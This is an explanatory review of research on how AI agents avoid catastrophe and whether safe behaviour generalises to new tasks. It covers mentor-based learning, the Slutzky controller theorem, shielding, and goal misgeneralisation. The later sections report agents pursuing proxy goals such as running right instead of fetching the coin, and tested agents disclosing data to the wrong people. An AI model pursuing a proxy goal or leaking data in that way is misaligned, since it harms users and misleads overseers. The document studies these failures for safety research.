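- Similar inputs call for similar actions. If the agent copies what the mentor did on a nearby input, the added risk is at most proportional to the distance between the two inputs. The authors call this local generalisation.
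- The mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. Either the class has a finite VC dimension and no small region of inputs is too likely, or it has a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure for when an adversary picks the inputs one by one.

The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy. Occasionally, at random, it asks the mentor what to do and lowers the weights of the policies that disagree with the answer. On other steps, it picks a policy according to the weights and takes the action that policy proposes if the mentor has already taken the same action on a similar input. Otherwise it asks the mentor. The weights limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the check for similar inputs limits how dangerous each mistake can be.

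How often the agent has to ask the mentor depends on n, the number of features that describe an input. Over T steps, the number of questions grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), and the gap between the agent's and the mentor's chances of avoiding catastrophe shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+1)). With one feature and a million steps, the agent asks on about 10% of steps and the gap is about 1 percentage point. With ten features and the same number of steps, it asks on about 72% of steps and the gap is about 50 percentage points. Reducing that 72% to 10% would take about 10^42 steps.

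These are worst-case bounds, and a real agent might do far better. But they help clarify Plaut and colleagues' main conclusion, that avoiding catastrophe with a mentor is no harder than ordinary online learning. This means that the same classes of policy are learnable in both cases, not that the agent needs the same amount of experience.

The 2025 paper extends the guarantee to MDPs with infinitely many states, irreversible actions and no restarts, where the agent must earn reward as well as avoid disaster. The gap between the agent's total reward and the mentor's grows more slowly than the number of steps, as does the number of questions the agent asks. The proof reduces this problem to the earlier one, because an algorithm that can avoid catastrophe in every setting that meets the assumptions must follow the mentor closely enough to earn nearly the same reward. The bound still gets worse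 quickly as the number of features grows.

### What caution costs

One way for an agent to be safe without knowing the right action in every situation is to ask a mentor for help. It only has to recognise when it doesn't know what to do. If no mentor is available, it could do nothing, provided that doing nothing is safe, which it isn't for a car on a motorway.

An agent that stops whenever it is unsure leaves the task undone and learns nothing from stopping, so it may keep stopping in the same situations forever. If it could ask a mentor instead, the answer would make similar inputs familiar. To improve without a mentor, it has to take some risks. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) gives an algorithm for an agent with a safe fallback action and no mentor. The agent's performance approaches the best possible in the limit, but this result requires stronger assumptions than those needed with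 a mentor.

Agents can sometimes be made more cautious without new training data and with little loss of helpfulness. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) tested language-model agents that could quit a task. By default, the agents tended to act even when there was danger. The researchers then added an instruction that the agents could quit, and should do so if they couldn't rule out harmful consequences. On a scale from 0 to 3, safety rose by 0.4 on average and helpfulness fell by only 0.03. The agents weren't trained on any new data, so a lack of data can't explain all of their unsafe behaviour. They could apparently already recognise some of the risky situations but weren't inclined to stop. When an instruction is merely ambiguous, though, asking the user what they meant would usually be better than quitting.

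A cautious agent can also start from a complete policy that is safe but unproductive, and move away from it as it gathers evidence. In *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2026), the agent first practises on many related tasks in simulation, where violations do no harm. It learns a near-best policy for each distinct kind of task, plus one policy that is safe on all of them. On a new, real task, it begins with the safe policy and follows the most promising of the others on a small share of runs. It increases that share if the results match the simulation, and otherwise drops that candidate and tries the next one.

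With high probability, every policy the agent uses on the real task satisfies the constraint, which is a stronger promise than a safe policy at the end. The promise again concerns averages over runs, and the agent restarts after each run, so this doesn't solve the problem of a single fatal mistake. It also requires that one policy is safe on every possible task with some margin ξ to spare. The experience needed on the new task is on the order of

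C·H⁵ / (ξ²ε²),

where C is the number of simulated tasks it takes to have one very similar to almost any task the agent might meet. Ni and Kamgarpour prove that no algorithm can do better in the worst case. Comparable bounds for learning without a safety constraint don't contain ξ, so a thin safety margin again makes learning slower.

Whether practice helps depends on how many ways the tasks can vary. The best known method for exploring safely without practice needs on the order of S²A·H⁶/(ξ²ε²) samples, so for an environment the size of the delivery robot's, practice helps if C is below about 500,000. With ξ = ε = 0.5, the simulated tasks have to match the real one to within about 0.00025. If the tasks vary evenly in one respect, such as the friction of the floor, C is about 4,000 and the agent needs roughly a hundredth of the real-world experience it would need without practice. If they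 vary in two respects, C is about 16 million, and by these bounds the agent would do better to learn the real task from scratch.

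## Do agents need more training tasks to act safely on new tasks?

The learners in these results all gather experience in the environment where they have to be safe, but many real agents don't. A user describes a new job, and the agent has to do it safely the first time, using only what it learned from other jobs. Besides the office agent, Slutzky and colleagues studied a simulated drone and a standard type of control problem, for which they also proved a theorem.

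### A different controller for every task

Take a heating system that keeps the rooms of a building near their target temperatures. Let x list how far each room is from its target, let u list the heating (or cooling) of each room, and let w stand for disturbances such as draughts. After one step, the new deviations are

Ax + Bu + Dw.

The matrix A describes how much of the old deviations is left if nobody heats, B the effect of heating and D the effect of draughts. Each step also has a cost,

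xᵀQx + uᵀRu.

The first term is the harm done by wrong temperatures and the second is the cost of heating. With a single room, they are qx² and ru². The task is Q, which sets how much each deviation matters. A room full of vaccines needs a larger q than a room full of bicycles. A, B, D and R are the same for every task, and the size of Q is at most 1.

For problems of this type, a good controller multiplies the deviations by a fixed matrix K to get the heating. The ordinary controller, called the linear-quadratic regulator, minimises the expected cost when disturbances are random and average out to zero. The safe controller is designed for the worst disturbances, so it is safe in the sense of handling risk. It minimises the highest possible ratio of total cost to total squared disturbance, a property engineers call H∞-robustness.

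Each task Q needs its own controller K. A learner that has seen the right K for some tasks has to work out K for the others, so it is learning a map from tasks to controllers. Slutzky and colleagues compare the Lipschitz constants of two such maps, one to the ordinary controllers and one to the safe ones. A function's Lipschitz constant is the greatest rate at which its output can change as its input changes. If K changes sharply with Q, the controller for a training task is a poor guide to the controller for a similar new task.

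### One room

The reason for the difference is easiest to see with one room. Suppose 10% of any deviation remains after one step without heating (a = 0.1), each unit of heating changes the temperature by 0.3 degrees (b = 0.3), and r = 1. The controller applies k units of heating or cooling per degree of deviation, so the share remaining after one step is s = a − bk.

After a single draught, the deviations are proportional to 1, s, s² and so on, and their squares add up to 1/(1 − s²). The ordinary controller picks the k that minimises

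(q + rk²) / (1 − s²).

A steady draught does more damage, because its effects build up to 1/(1 − |s|) times the effect of one step. The safe controller minimises

(q + rk²) / (1 − |s|)².

Without any heating, the leftover 10% raises the ordinary cost by only 1% but the worst-case cost by 23%. The ordinary controller therefore gains little by acting, whatever the task. As q rises from 0 to 1, its k rises from 0 to 0.028, while the safe controller's k rises to 0.33.

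The ordinary map has a maximum slope of ab/(r(1 − a²)), and the safe map has a maximum slope of b/(r(1 − a)). The safe maximum is 1 + 1/a times the ordinary one, which is 11 times in this room and more than 2 times in any room where deviations die out. This ratio grows without limit as a approaches zero, because the ordinary slope goes to zero while the safe slope hardly changes. The ordinary slope vanishes because a controller barely has to depend on the task when the room settles quickly by itself.

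In this room both maps are almost straight lines, and the safe one is steeper only because its values are larger. A learner that has to get k right to within 10% of its typical size needs about the same number of training tasks for either map, so by that standard the safe map is not 11 times harder to learn.

The safe map can even be flatter than the ordinary one over much of its range. In a second room, with a = 0.25 and b = 1, the safe k rises five times as steeply as the ordinary k at first. But it reaches 0.25 when q is about 0.19 and stays there for every larger q, because a k of 0.25 removes the whole deviation in one step. The ordinary k triples between that point and q = 1, so for tasks in that range, safe behaviour is easier to transfer than ordinary behaviour.

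### The theorem

With many rooms, the size of a matrix takes the place of a single number. ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A can stretch any list of deviations, and ‖R⁻¹‖ is large when some form of heating is cheap. Slutzky and colleagues first prove, in their Lemma 1, that the ordinary map can't be too steep:

Lip(K_ordinary) ≤ 2‖A‖ ‖B‖ ‖R⁻¹‖ (1 + 2‖B‖² ‖R⁻¹‖).

Their Theorem 1 compares the two maps:

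Lip(K_safe) ≥ α³ / (‖A‖ (2 + 4‖B‖² ‖R⁻¹‖)) × Lip(K_ordinary).

The lemma needs one assumption and the theorem needs two more. First, the system has to settle quickly by itself. The limit on ‖A‖ depends on the other matrices but is never above 0.414. Second, A, B and D have to be symmetric and commute with each other and with R, so the problem splits into directions that don't affect each other. Third, disturbances must be able to reach the direction that comes closest to being the slowest to settle, the most responsive to control and the least penalised for control, and deviations in that direction must not vanish at once. The alignment factor α is 1 if that direction is all three and smaller if it isn't.

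Suppose that α = 1 and ‖R⁻¹‖ = 1. In the first room, where ‖A‖ = 0.1 and ‖B‖ = 0.3, the coefficient is about 4.2, so the safe map is at least 4.2 times as steep. In the second room, where ‖A‖ = 0.25 and ‖B‖ = 1, the coefficient is about 0.67, which allows the safe map to be the flatter one.

Slutzky and colleagues acknowledge this gap and call for a stronger theorem. Much of the weakness comes from simplifying the formula at the end of their proof. Keeping the tighter bounds from earlier in the proof gives coefficients of about 10 and 1.9 instead of 4.2 and 0.67, which is closer to the true ratios of 11 and 5 in the two rooms.

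The proof of the lemma uses the Riccati equation, which determines the ordinary controller and can be solved by starting from a guess and repeatedly applying the same operation. Under the first assumption, each application at least halves the distance between any two guesses. A change in Q therefore moves the solution by at most twice the size of that change, and the formula for K then gives a limit on how far the controller moves.

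For the safe map, the proof only needs one place where the map is steep. Slutzky and colleagues use tasks that also split into separate directions, so that each direction is a one-room problem with the solution given above. The worst-case cost of the whole system is then the highest of the directions' worst-case costs. They construct a task where one chosen direction has clearly the highest cost. Around that task, the safe controller has to use the one-room solution in that direction, so the map's slope there is at least |b|/(r(1 − |a|)). Dividing this by the limit from the lemma gives the theorem.

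To test whether the result depends on the assumptions, they also dropped them and drew 90 random systems, each with four state variables. They estimated both Lipschitz constants from up to 4,800 tasks per system, and the safe map consistently had the larger one.

### Two rooms, and a choice of safe controller

With more than one direction, the safe map can also be steep because a change in one direction can alter the safe controller in another. For example, in two separate rooms like the first one, each with a = 0.1, b = 0.3 and q = 0.5, the safe controller uses k = 0.167. If the first room's q rises to 0.6, then by the equations that Slutzky and colleagues use to define the safe controller, k rises to 0.20 in that room but falls to 0.051 in the second, even though nothing there has changed.

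This happens because the guarantee covers the building as a whole. The first room now has the higher worst-case cost, so it sets the level that the controller guarantees. The second room only has to stay within that level, so the controller becomes much less cautious there. The change is abrupt. Raising the first room's q by just 0.005 lowers k in the second from 0.167 to 0.122, and the drop in k per unit of q grows without limit as the increase in q gets smaller.

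None of this is necessary for safety. Slutzky and colleagues prove that a controller that treats each direction separately has the same worst-case cost. In the example, it would leave k at 0.167 in the second room. They mention that several controllers may be equally good, and they use the one from the standard equations as their safe teacher throughout. The theorem doesn't depend on this choice, because the best k is unique in the direction with the highest cost, but the experiments on linear control might. A student copying the standard controller must learn abrupt changes that an equally safe teacher wouldn't make, which may partly explain why the measured gap is so large.

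How sharply safe behaviour varies with the task depends on how strict a safety guarantee people ask for. The safe controller gives the strictest guarantee possible, and controllers with a less strict guarantee are closer to the ordinary one. If the first room's controller only has to guarantee a worst-case cost within 10% of the minimum, the standard equations give a map that starts out about 4.5 times as steep as the ordinary one, instead of 11 times.

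### From steepness to a number of tasks

To connect Lipschitz constants with a number of training tasks, Slutzky and colleagues rely on earlier literature, and they list this among their limitations.

The simplest connection is a covering argument. Suppose that it takes D numbers to describe a task, and that a learner handles each new task by copying the controller of the nearest training task. If the map has Lipschitz constant L, the learner's error is at most L times the distance between the two tasks. To keep the error below η, it needs a training task within η/L of every possible task, and filling a D-dimensional space that densely takes on the order of

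(L/η)^D

tasks. Doubling L therefore multiplies the number by 2^D. If all the learner knows about the map is its Lipschitz constant, it can't do fundamentally better, because the map could have a bump between the training tasks that none of them reveals.

If each task is described by two numbers, doubling L quadruples the number of tasks. The main linear experiments have ten state variables, and a symmetric 10 × 10 matrix Q has 55 independent entries, so doubling L would multiply the number of tasks by 2^55, or about 36 quadrillion.

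The map has structure that a learner can use. Anyone who knows A, B, D and R can solve the equations for any Q and get the exact safe controller without any training tasks. In the one-room case, a learner that knows only that k rises in a straight line and then stays constant can find the whole map from two well-chosen tasks. Neural networks don't start with this knowledge, but they pick up regularities that are left out of the covering argument. The student that learned the ordinary map in 55 dimensions had a very small error after 64,000 training tasks, far fewer than the 2^55 points in a grid with only two values for each of the 55 numbers.

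So the theorem is a reason to expect safe behaviour to be harder to transfer, but it doesn't establish whether agents would need 10% more training tasks or a billion times as many.

### What the students learned

In every experiment, one student learned to imitate a safe teacher and another to imitate a teacher that ignored safety. Their errors on new tasks were as follows.

| Setting | Training tasks | Safe teacher | Ordinary teacher |
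|---|---|---|---|
| Linear control, student sees the teacher's K | 64,000 | 12.7% | 0.14% |
| Linear control, student sees single actions | 800 | 40.2% | 0.34% |
| Drone, avoiding forbidden cubes | 30 | 1.4% | 0.25% |
| Drone, handling a worst-case force | 30 | 1.9% | 0.25% |
| Customer-records agent | 24 | 25.9% | 16.9% |

For the controllers and drones, the error is the squared distance between the student's output and the teacher's, divided by the squared size of the teacher's. Slutzky and colleagues multiply this by 10,000, so their paper lists the first row as 1,265.53 and 14.16. Squaring makes the contrast look larger. Without it, the safe student's controllers were off by about 36% of the size of the teacher's, compared with 4% for the ordinary student.

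That is still a big difference, and poor training doesn't explain it. On the 64,000 training tasks, the safe student matched its teacher with an error of 0.01%, compared with 0.13% for the ordinary student. Larger controllers don't explain it either, because the error is relative. These systems have ‖A‖ = 0.5, which is outside the theorem's range, so the effect isn't limited to systems that settle quickly.

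The paper doesn't show how error changes with the number of training tasks when everything else is held fixed. The appendices repeat the linear experiments with 15 and 20 state variables, but the number of tasks changes along with the size of the system. The closest evidence is the comparison between the first two rows. With 80 times as many tasks, the safe student's error was about a third as large. Under the covering argument, error in 55 dimensions would fall by only about 15%, so more tasks may help much more than the worst case implies. The comparison is rough because the two students also learned from different kinds of data.

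More tasks would be easiest to collect in the drone experiment. Each flight lasts two seconds, and the task is to reach a target on a grid at a fixed height, which two numbers describe. The safe teacher for risk avoidance had learned to stay out of 25 forbidden cubes. The one for risk handling had trained against an adversary that could push the drone with a force of up to a fifth of the drone's weight. In two dimensions, the covering argument makes the squared error inversely proportional to the number of tasks. If the students followed that rule, the safe ones would need about 175 targets for avoidance and 235 for handling, instead of 30, to match the ordinary student's error. Nobody has run this test. The rule could fail for avoidance, because moving the target slightly may switch the best route from one side of a cube to the other, and near such a switch the map has no finite Lipschitz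 constant.

The customer-records agent had 30 kinds of form-filling task, and the student, Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters, trained on 24 of them. The safe teacher's instructions included seven rules, such as warning the user immediately before entering a phone number that didn't have exactly ten digits. Some fields were deliberately invalid so that there was something to warn about. The student never saw the rules and had to infer them from the demonstrations.

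### Distance from the teacher is not harm

Imitation error is a reasonable way to compare the two students, since safety changes how much reward they can get, but it can be a misleading measure of how dangerous each student is.

In the first room with q = 1, suppose a student uses the ordinary k of 0.028 when the safe teacher would use 0.33. Its error by the table's measure is 84%, but its worst-case cost is only 9% above the lowest possible. With two rooms, the controller that treats each room separately is exactly as safe as the standard one, yet its error measured against the standard one would be 31%. Neither example proves that the students in the experiments were safe, and in other systems a small departure from the teacher's controller could make a student much less safe. But we can infer almost nothing from a 12.7% error about how well a controller withstands disturbances.

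The same problem affects the drone. A student that passes a cube on the left when its teacher passed on the right counts as wrong, even if it never enters the cube. Slutzky and colleagues scored the drone students on situations from the teacher's flights, but don't report how often a student would have entered a cube when flying by itself. This could also happen more often than the error suggests, because small mistakes can add up over a flight and take the drone to positions the teacher never visited.

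For the customer-records agent, an action counts as correct only if its text exactly matches the teacher's. Warnings are free text, so a student that gives the right warning in different words gets no credit. The safe teacher took 2,673 actions for the same work that took the ordinary teacher 2,349, which suggests that about 12% of its actions were warnings. If the safe teacher's student had got every warning wrong on new tasks and matched the ordinary student's accuracy on everything else, its error rate would have been 27%, compared with the 25.9% observed. On familiar tasks, the same calculation suggests that only about a fifth of the warnings were wrong.

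If this is correct, almost the whole gap comes from the warnings, but it isn't clear whether the student left them out, which would be a safety failure, or phrased them differently, which would be harmless. The researchers had a program that automatically checks whether an agent obeyed the rules, so they could have counted violations, but they don't report a count for the students.

Singapore's AI safety institute and its Korean counterpart tested three finished agents directly for harm, using realistic tasks that involved handling data (Singapore AISI, 2026). None of the agents was fully correct and fully safe in every scenario. Agents that completed a task often also looked up information they didn't need or disclosed it to the wrong people. The institutes conclude that evaluators should measure capability and data-handling safety separately. Their results support the idea that competence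 doesn't ensure safety. But the test didn't compare familiar tasks with new ones, so it can't show that safety generalises worse than capability.

### How far the conclusion reaches

In their abstract, Slutzky and colleagues attribute these failures to "an inherent property of safety itself". In a later version of their conclusion, they write more cautiously that the failures "can also reflect" such a property. The cautious version fits the evidence better, because the theorem leaves out risk avoidance and covers only linear-quadratic control tasks that differ in Q, with the cost of control held fixed.

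The experiments cover more kinds of safety, but all the students learned by imitation. An agent that learns by acting and receiving feedback could find its own way of being safe, which might vary less from task to task than the teacher's. The language-model student was also very small by current standards, and training changed only a small set of added weights. A larger model might recognise from 24 kinds of form that the rule about phone numbers applies to all forms.

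Giving the student the safe teacher's written rules would have tested whether it needed more training tasks or just a statement of what it was supposed to do. The tasks did specify the agent's goal, so these results aren't evidence about cases where training leaves the goal ambiguous.

Slutzky and colleagues conclude that more training on a subset of tasks is not enough. They suggest looking for representations of tasks and safety that make the relationship between them simpler. The two rooms show how this might work. A learner that treats each room separately only has to learn how one number depends on another, and nothing in the first room can affect what it does in the second.

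### Safety rules that are the same for every task

The map from tasks to safe behaviour can be complicated even if the safety requirement is simple. In the drone experiment, the forbidden cubes are in the same places for every target, but the route around them changes from task to task. A student that imitates complete flights has to learn how to reach the target, where the cubes are and how to fly around them, all without receiving the cubes' positions as an input.

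An engineer could instead use separate components for reaching the target and avoiding the cubes. The first flies towards the target and ignores the cubes, which the ordinary student learned to do quite well from 30 targets. The second checks each action before the drone takes it and replaces any that would cause a collision with a cube. *Robustifying RL Agents for Safe Transfer through Action Disturbances* (2024) describes this approach, called shielding. The check depends on the drone's position, speed and next action, but not on its target, so it needs no training tasks and works equally well for new and old targets.

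The combined system's behaviour may still change sharply with its task, since a small change in the target can activate the filter. The Lipschitz constant of the whole map could therefore be as high as before. But no learner has to infer that map from examples, so the constant no longer determines how many training tasks are needed.

A filter needs a good model of how the drone moves, because the drone can't stop instantly and the filter has to predict far enough ahead to leave room for braking. It also needs a safe alternative action. If it merely stops the drone in front of every cube, the drone may never arrive. Getting around the cubes is again a matter of competence and may take more training.

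A filter could also enforce most of the rules for the customer-records agent. A check for a ten-digit phone number, or for a due date before the start date, works the same way on any kind of form. The researchers had already written code to check for compliance afterwards. Similar code could run before each action and insert the warning if the agent had left it out. With this filter, safe behaviour on a new form would require no more training tasks than competent behaviour does.

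A filter works less well for risk handling. It can block a bad action, but when a gust hits the drone or a draught cools the building, the system needs to respond well, and the best response depends on the task. A filter also fails where the task determines what counts as unsafe. In Singapore AISI's scenarios, agents disclosed information to inappropriate recipients. Sending a customer's address to a courier may be necessary in one job and a leak in another, and a filter without information about the task can't distinguish the two cases.

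For such cases, the check requires judgement, which an agent may have to learn. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* describes a method called MOSAIC, in which a language-model agent makes a plan, explicitly checks whether it is safe, and then either acts or refuses. The agents learned from comparisons between pairs of complete attempts instead of copying a teacher. The researchers tested the method with three fairly small models on kinds of task that differed from the training data, including harmful requests, instructions hidden by attackers and possible leaks of private information. Harmful behaviour fell by up to 50%, and performance on harmless tasks stayed the same or improved.

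That is evidence against the idea that each new task needs its own safety training, since the agents applied one learned habit of checking to very different tasks. It is weaker evidence about the size of the gap. Even in the best case, about half of the harmful behaviour remained, and comparing agents with and without the method doesn't measure how many training tasks they would have needed to remove the rest.

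## What happens to safety as agents train in more varied environments?

The customer-records agent trained on 24 kinds of task, and nobody has repeated the experiment with 240. This sort of test is much easier to run in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by acting and receiving rewards, because a program can generate as many training environments as researchers want.

Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, ran an early version of this experiment on five-by-five grids. Each grid has one goal square, worth +1, and one lava square, worth −1. An episode ends when the agent reaches either square or after 50 steps. The researchers treated running out of time on a new grid as an acceptable failure and stepping into lava as a catastrophe, so they could measure competence and safety separately.

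The standard agent was a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the future reward of each possible move. It trained until its performance on the training grids stopped improving. It never became perfect on new grids, and when it failed, it often walked into the lava instead of harmlessly running out of time. It still did this after training on 1,000 grids.

A shortage of lava in training is an unlikely explanation. If each of the 25 squares is equally likely to hold it, about 40 of the 1,000 training grids have lava on any given square, so the agent had many chances to learn about every dangerous step. But the network estimates values for whole scenes, so the same dangerous step is a different input when the goal is somewhere else.

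Two changes reduced catastrophes considerably without adding training grids. One was to average the estimates of nine networks that had started from different random weights. The other was to add a "blocker", a second network that learned to recognise moves that lead into lava and vetoed them on new grids. The blocker learned this from the agent's stored training experience, which therefore contained information about danger that the original agent wasn't using well. However, with more than 100 training grids, the agent solved fewer new grids with the blocker than without it, possibly because the blocker also vetoed some safe moves.

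Training on more grids does seem to help eventually. Kenton and colleagues cite earlier experiments on similar grids in which 10,000 training environments were enough for agents to generalise perfectly, although those experiments did not measure safety separately.

The simple remedies stopped working in a harder game, CoinRun, where the agent runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. The researchers removed every hazard except lava and trained agents on 10, 25, 50 or 200 levels. Combining five agents did not significantly change the number of catastrophes. On the grids, the catastrophe comes one step after the mistake, but in CoinRun an agent lands in lava several steps after it jumps, and it can't change course in mid-air. When the five agents had trained on only 10 levels, disagreement between them helped predict a fall one step ahead, but by then it may be too late to prevent it.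 Disagreement was less useful for predicting falls further ahead.

Experience of varied environments can also help an agent estimate risk in a new one. *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (Zhang, Cheung and colleagues, 2020) trained agents in a range of simulated environments to predict the results of their actions and how uncertain those predictions were. In a new environment, the agents then avoided actions that might lead to catastrophe. On tasks such as driving a car and balancing a pole, they earned more reward with fewer failures than other agents that adapt to new environments.

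### From one patient to nine others

A more realistic example is the treatment of diabetes, where patients differ in how quickly they absorb food and how strongly they respond to insulin. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested eight algorithms meant to keep an agent within a safety limit. The agents recommended insulin doses and meals for simulated patients. Each agent trained on one patient and was then tested on others, nine for each type of diabetes and treatment.

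Seven of the eight algorithms kept blood glucose in the healthy range 83–89% of the time for the training patient, but only 74–78% of the time for new patients. Their scores on a clinical risk index, which should stay below 5, rose from 3.3–4.8 to 5.7–6.6. The eighth algorithm failed to learn the task, keeping glucose in the healthy range only 37% of the time even for the training patient.

These agents clearly generalised badly, but the results don't show that safety generalised worse than competence. Keeping glucose in range is both the agent's job and the main measure of the patient's safety, and even the reward in training was largely a predicted reduction in risk, so competence and safety fell together. The researchers also didn't vary the number of training patients, so we don't know whether closing most of the gap would have taken five patients or hundreds. Nor can we tell whether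 safe treatment varies more sharply from patient to patient than merely adequate treatment does, as the Lipschitz explanation would suggest.

Kwon and colleagues reduced the gap with a shield that predicts a patient's glucose over the next two hours for each of several possible actions. The shield then makes the agent less likely to choose the ones that look dangerous. For type 2 patients with insulin pumps, the shield raised the time in range from 82% to 95% for one algorithm and from 79% to 93% for another. For type 2 patients without pumps, the gains ranged from less than one percentage point to about 12.

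A simpler shield with fixed rules, such as withholding insulin when glucose is low and falling, often made things worse. With one algorithm, it cut low-glucose events in type 1 patients from 13% to 3%, but high-glucose events rose from 2% to 14% and the risk index rose from 5.5 to over 9. Applying the same rule to everyone works less well than using information about each patient. The predictive shield adjusts its forecasts to each patient's recent readings, while the agent's own policy stays fixed. These gains also required training data for the forecasting model.

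### When skills carry over but goals don't

The lava and diabetes agents did badly at the tasks they were trained on. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent remains skilful in new situations but uses those skills to pursue a proxy goal, even though every reward it received in training was correct.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2022) demonstrated this with CoinRun. The agents trained on 100,000 levels with different layouts, obstacles and enemies, but the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, avoiding obstacles as competently as before.

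The 100,000 generated training levels were varied by most standards, but in every one, getting the coin and going to the right required the same behaviour and earned the same reward. Another million such levels would have made the agents better at jumping over obstacles without giving them any reason to prefer the coin.

The agents missed the coin much less often in tests when 2% of the training levels (2,000 in a set of 100,000) had it in a random place, and larger shares reduced the misses further. This required changing some of the existing levels but not adding any.

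Ruling out one proxy may leave others. The Langosco agents had one network for choosing actions and another for estimating future reward. The estimating network gave its highest values to positions by the wall at the end of the level, and the coin's presence made no noticeable difference. But when the researchers let agents pass through that wall, the agents kept moving right in all 114 cases where they reached it. The two networks had apparently learned different proxies from the same levels.

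A similar problem arose in a maze where the agent's goal was a piece of cheese. Agents that had always found the cheese in the top right corner still went there when the cheese was elsewhere. The researchers then trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner. As they enlarged the region, agents became better at finding cheese in the rest of the maze, but they still relied partly on location until the region was quite large. Most of those training mazes ruled out the exact corner as the goal, but the cheese was always in the same general area, so agents could still learn to go to that area.

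Langosco and colleagues point out that goal misgeneralisation requires training varied enough to produce robust skills. Agents that train on too few levels tend to memorise sequences of moves and get stuck when the level changes. Adding levels that vary only the obstacles could therefore make an agent more dangerous, for the reason given in *2-D Robustness*.

In CoinRun with a fixed coin, nothing in training counted against the proxy. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that did have some evidence against its proxy. The agent moves around a grid, gains a point for each apple it collects and loses one whenever a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, which are worth no points but destroy a monster on contact. The best strategy is to concentrate on shields while there are monsters and on apples once the monsters are gone.

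Agents that trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around. In 200-step tests, they often destroyed all the monsters and then kept favouring shields over apples. They had received rewards for apples but never for shields, so their experience contained the information needed to tell the goals apart. But preferring shields had reduced their reward very little during training.

Training on 100-step episodes fixed the problem, and these agents behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step episodes. Longer episodes regularly reach the stage without monsters, where the preference for shields hurts performance. Adding more 25-step episodes would have left that stage about as rare as before.

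### How many tasks it takes to tell two goals apart

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain more exactly what the extra coin positions and longer episodes provided. They call a level "distinguishing" if an agent can pursue the proxy goal perfectly and still do badly on the intended goal. In a non-distinguishing level, any agent that pursues the proxy perfectly also pursues the intended goal perfectly, so the reward can't penalize it for pursuing the proxy.

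If a fraction α of training tasks are distinguishing, a learner needs about 3/α random tasks for a 95% chance of seeing at least one, by the same calculation as for a rare hazard. That is about 150 tasks if α is 2% and about 3,000 if α is 0.1%. If α is zero, the learner will never see one, however many tasks it trains on.

An agent needs to meet at least one distinguishing task, but one may not be enough, because it may barely affect training. Suppose that total reward in each task runs from 0 to 1. An agent that always pursues the proxy loses nothing on non-distinguishing tasks and at most 1 on each distinguishing task, so its average loss is at most α, the fraction of tasks that are distinguishing. If α = 0.001, its average reward is within 0.001 of the best possible. Training that stops anywhere within 0.01 of the best may therefore produce this agent.

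The loss can be far larger after deployment. If 90% of real tasks are distinguishing and an agent pursuing the proxy goal loses at least 0.5 on each, its average loss is at least 0.45. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that whenever α is no larger than the error that remains after training, some agent that looks nearly optimal in training pursues the proxy goal throughout.

More tasks from the same source leave α unchanged, so they help only if they bring training closer to the optimum. The theorem also shows only that misgeneralisation is possible. Whether it happens depends on which goal is easier for the network to learn, and in CoinRun a share of 2% was enough to make the agent pursue the coin most of the time.

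### Searching for the levels that matter

One remedy is to judge the agent by its regret instead of its average reward. An agent's regret in a level is the best reward any agent could get there minus the reward it actually gets. The agent has zero regret in a maze where the cheese is walled off, because no agent could do better, and high regret in a maze where it walks past reachable cheese on its way to the corner. Minimax-regret training is designed to minimise the agent's highest regret across all possible levels.

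For agents that can see the whole level, the guarantee is simple to prove. Some policy acts optimally in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum therefore has a regret of at most ε in every level, and on average over any mixture of levels it meets later. This bound doesn't depend on the share α, because an adversary that picks the worst levels will find the distinguishing ones however rare they are. If the agent sees only part of the level, the guarantee can be weaker, because there may be no policy that does well in every level.

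The researchers compared this idea with domain randomisation, the standard method of drawing fresh training levels from a fixed source. They tested two practical approximations to minimax regret. Prioritised level replay (PLR) estimates the agent's regret on levels from the source, keeps those with the highest estimates and trains the agent on them. ACCEL does the same but also makes small random changes to the stored levels and keeps the changed versions with high estimated regret.

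Both need an estimate of the best possible reward, which can be the highest reward the agent has obtained in that level. The experiments also included an "oracle" that calculates the true maximum, which is feasible in a small maze but not in most real tasks.

The agents trained in three kinds of maze. Distinguishing levels made up between one in 100,000 and one in ten of the training levels, and all of the test levels.

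| Maze | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Share of distinguishing levels that domain randomisation needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

Below these shares, agents trained with domain randomisation still did well on ordinary levels but scored highly on the proxy goal in distinguishing levels, so they had the skills but the wrong goal. The thresholds differ by a factor of ten between two mazes that both involve finding cheese, so we can't assume CoinRun's 2% would be enough elsewhere. Longer training slightly lowered the share needed in the dish maze, which we would expect if the problem is that training stops too far from the optimum.

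In the corner maze, every regret-based method worked when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some worked with fewer. In all but one case, the methods trained agents on distinguishing levels more often than the source produced them. The strongest combination, ACCEL with the oracle, worked well in all three mazes at every positive share tested, down to one in 100,000. Agents often went to the cheese in some parts of the maze but not others. They succeeded over more of the maze with stronger methods or when distinguishing levels were more common.

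These methods improved the agent's goal by changing which levels it trained on, much as engineers can sample hazards directly instead of waiting for them to occur. But here nobody has to specify the proxy goal in advance, because high regret identifies the levels where that goal affects performance.

### Where the search fails

PLR can't select a distinguishing level until the source produces one. ACCEL had the same limitation in the main experiments, because its edits never turned an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. When the researchers allowed edits that could make this change, ACCEL prevented goal misgeneralisation even though the source contained no distinguishing levels.

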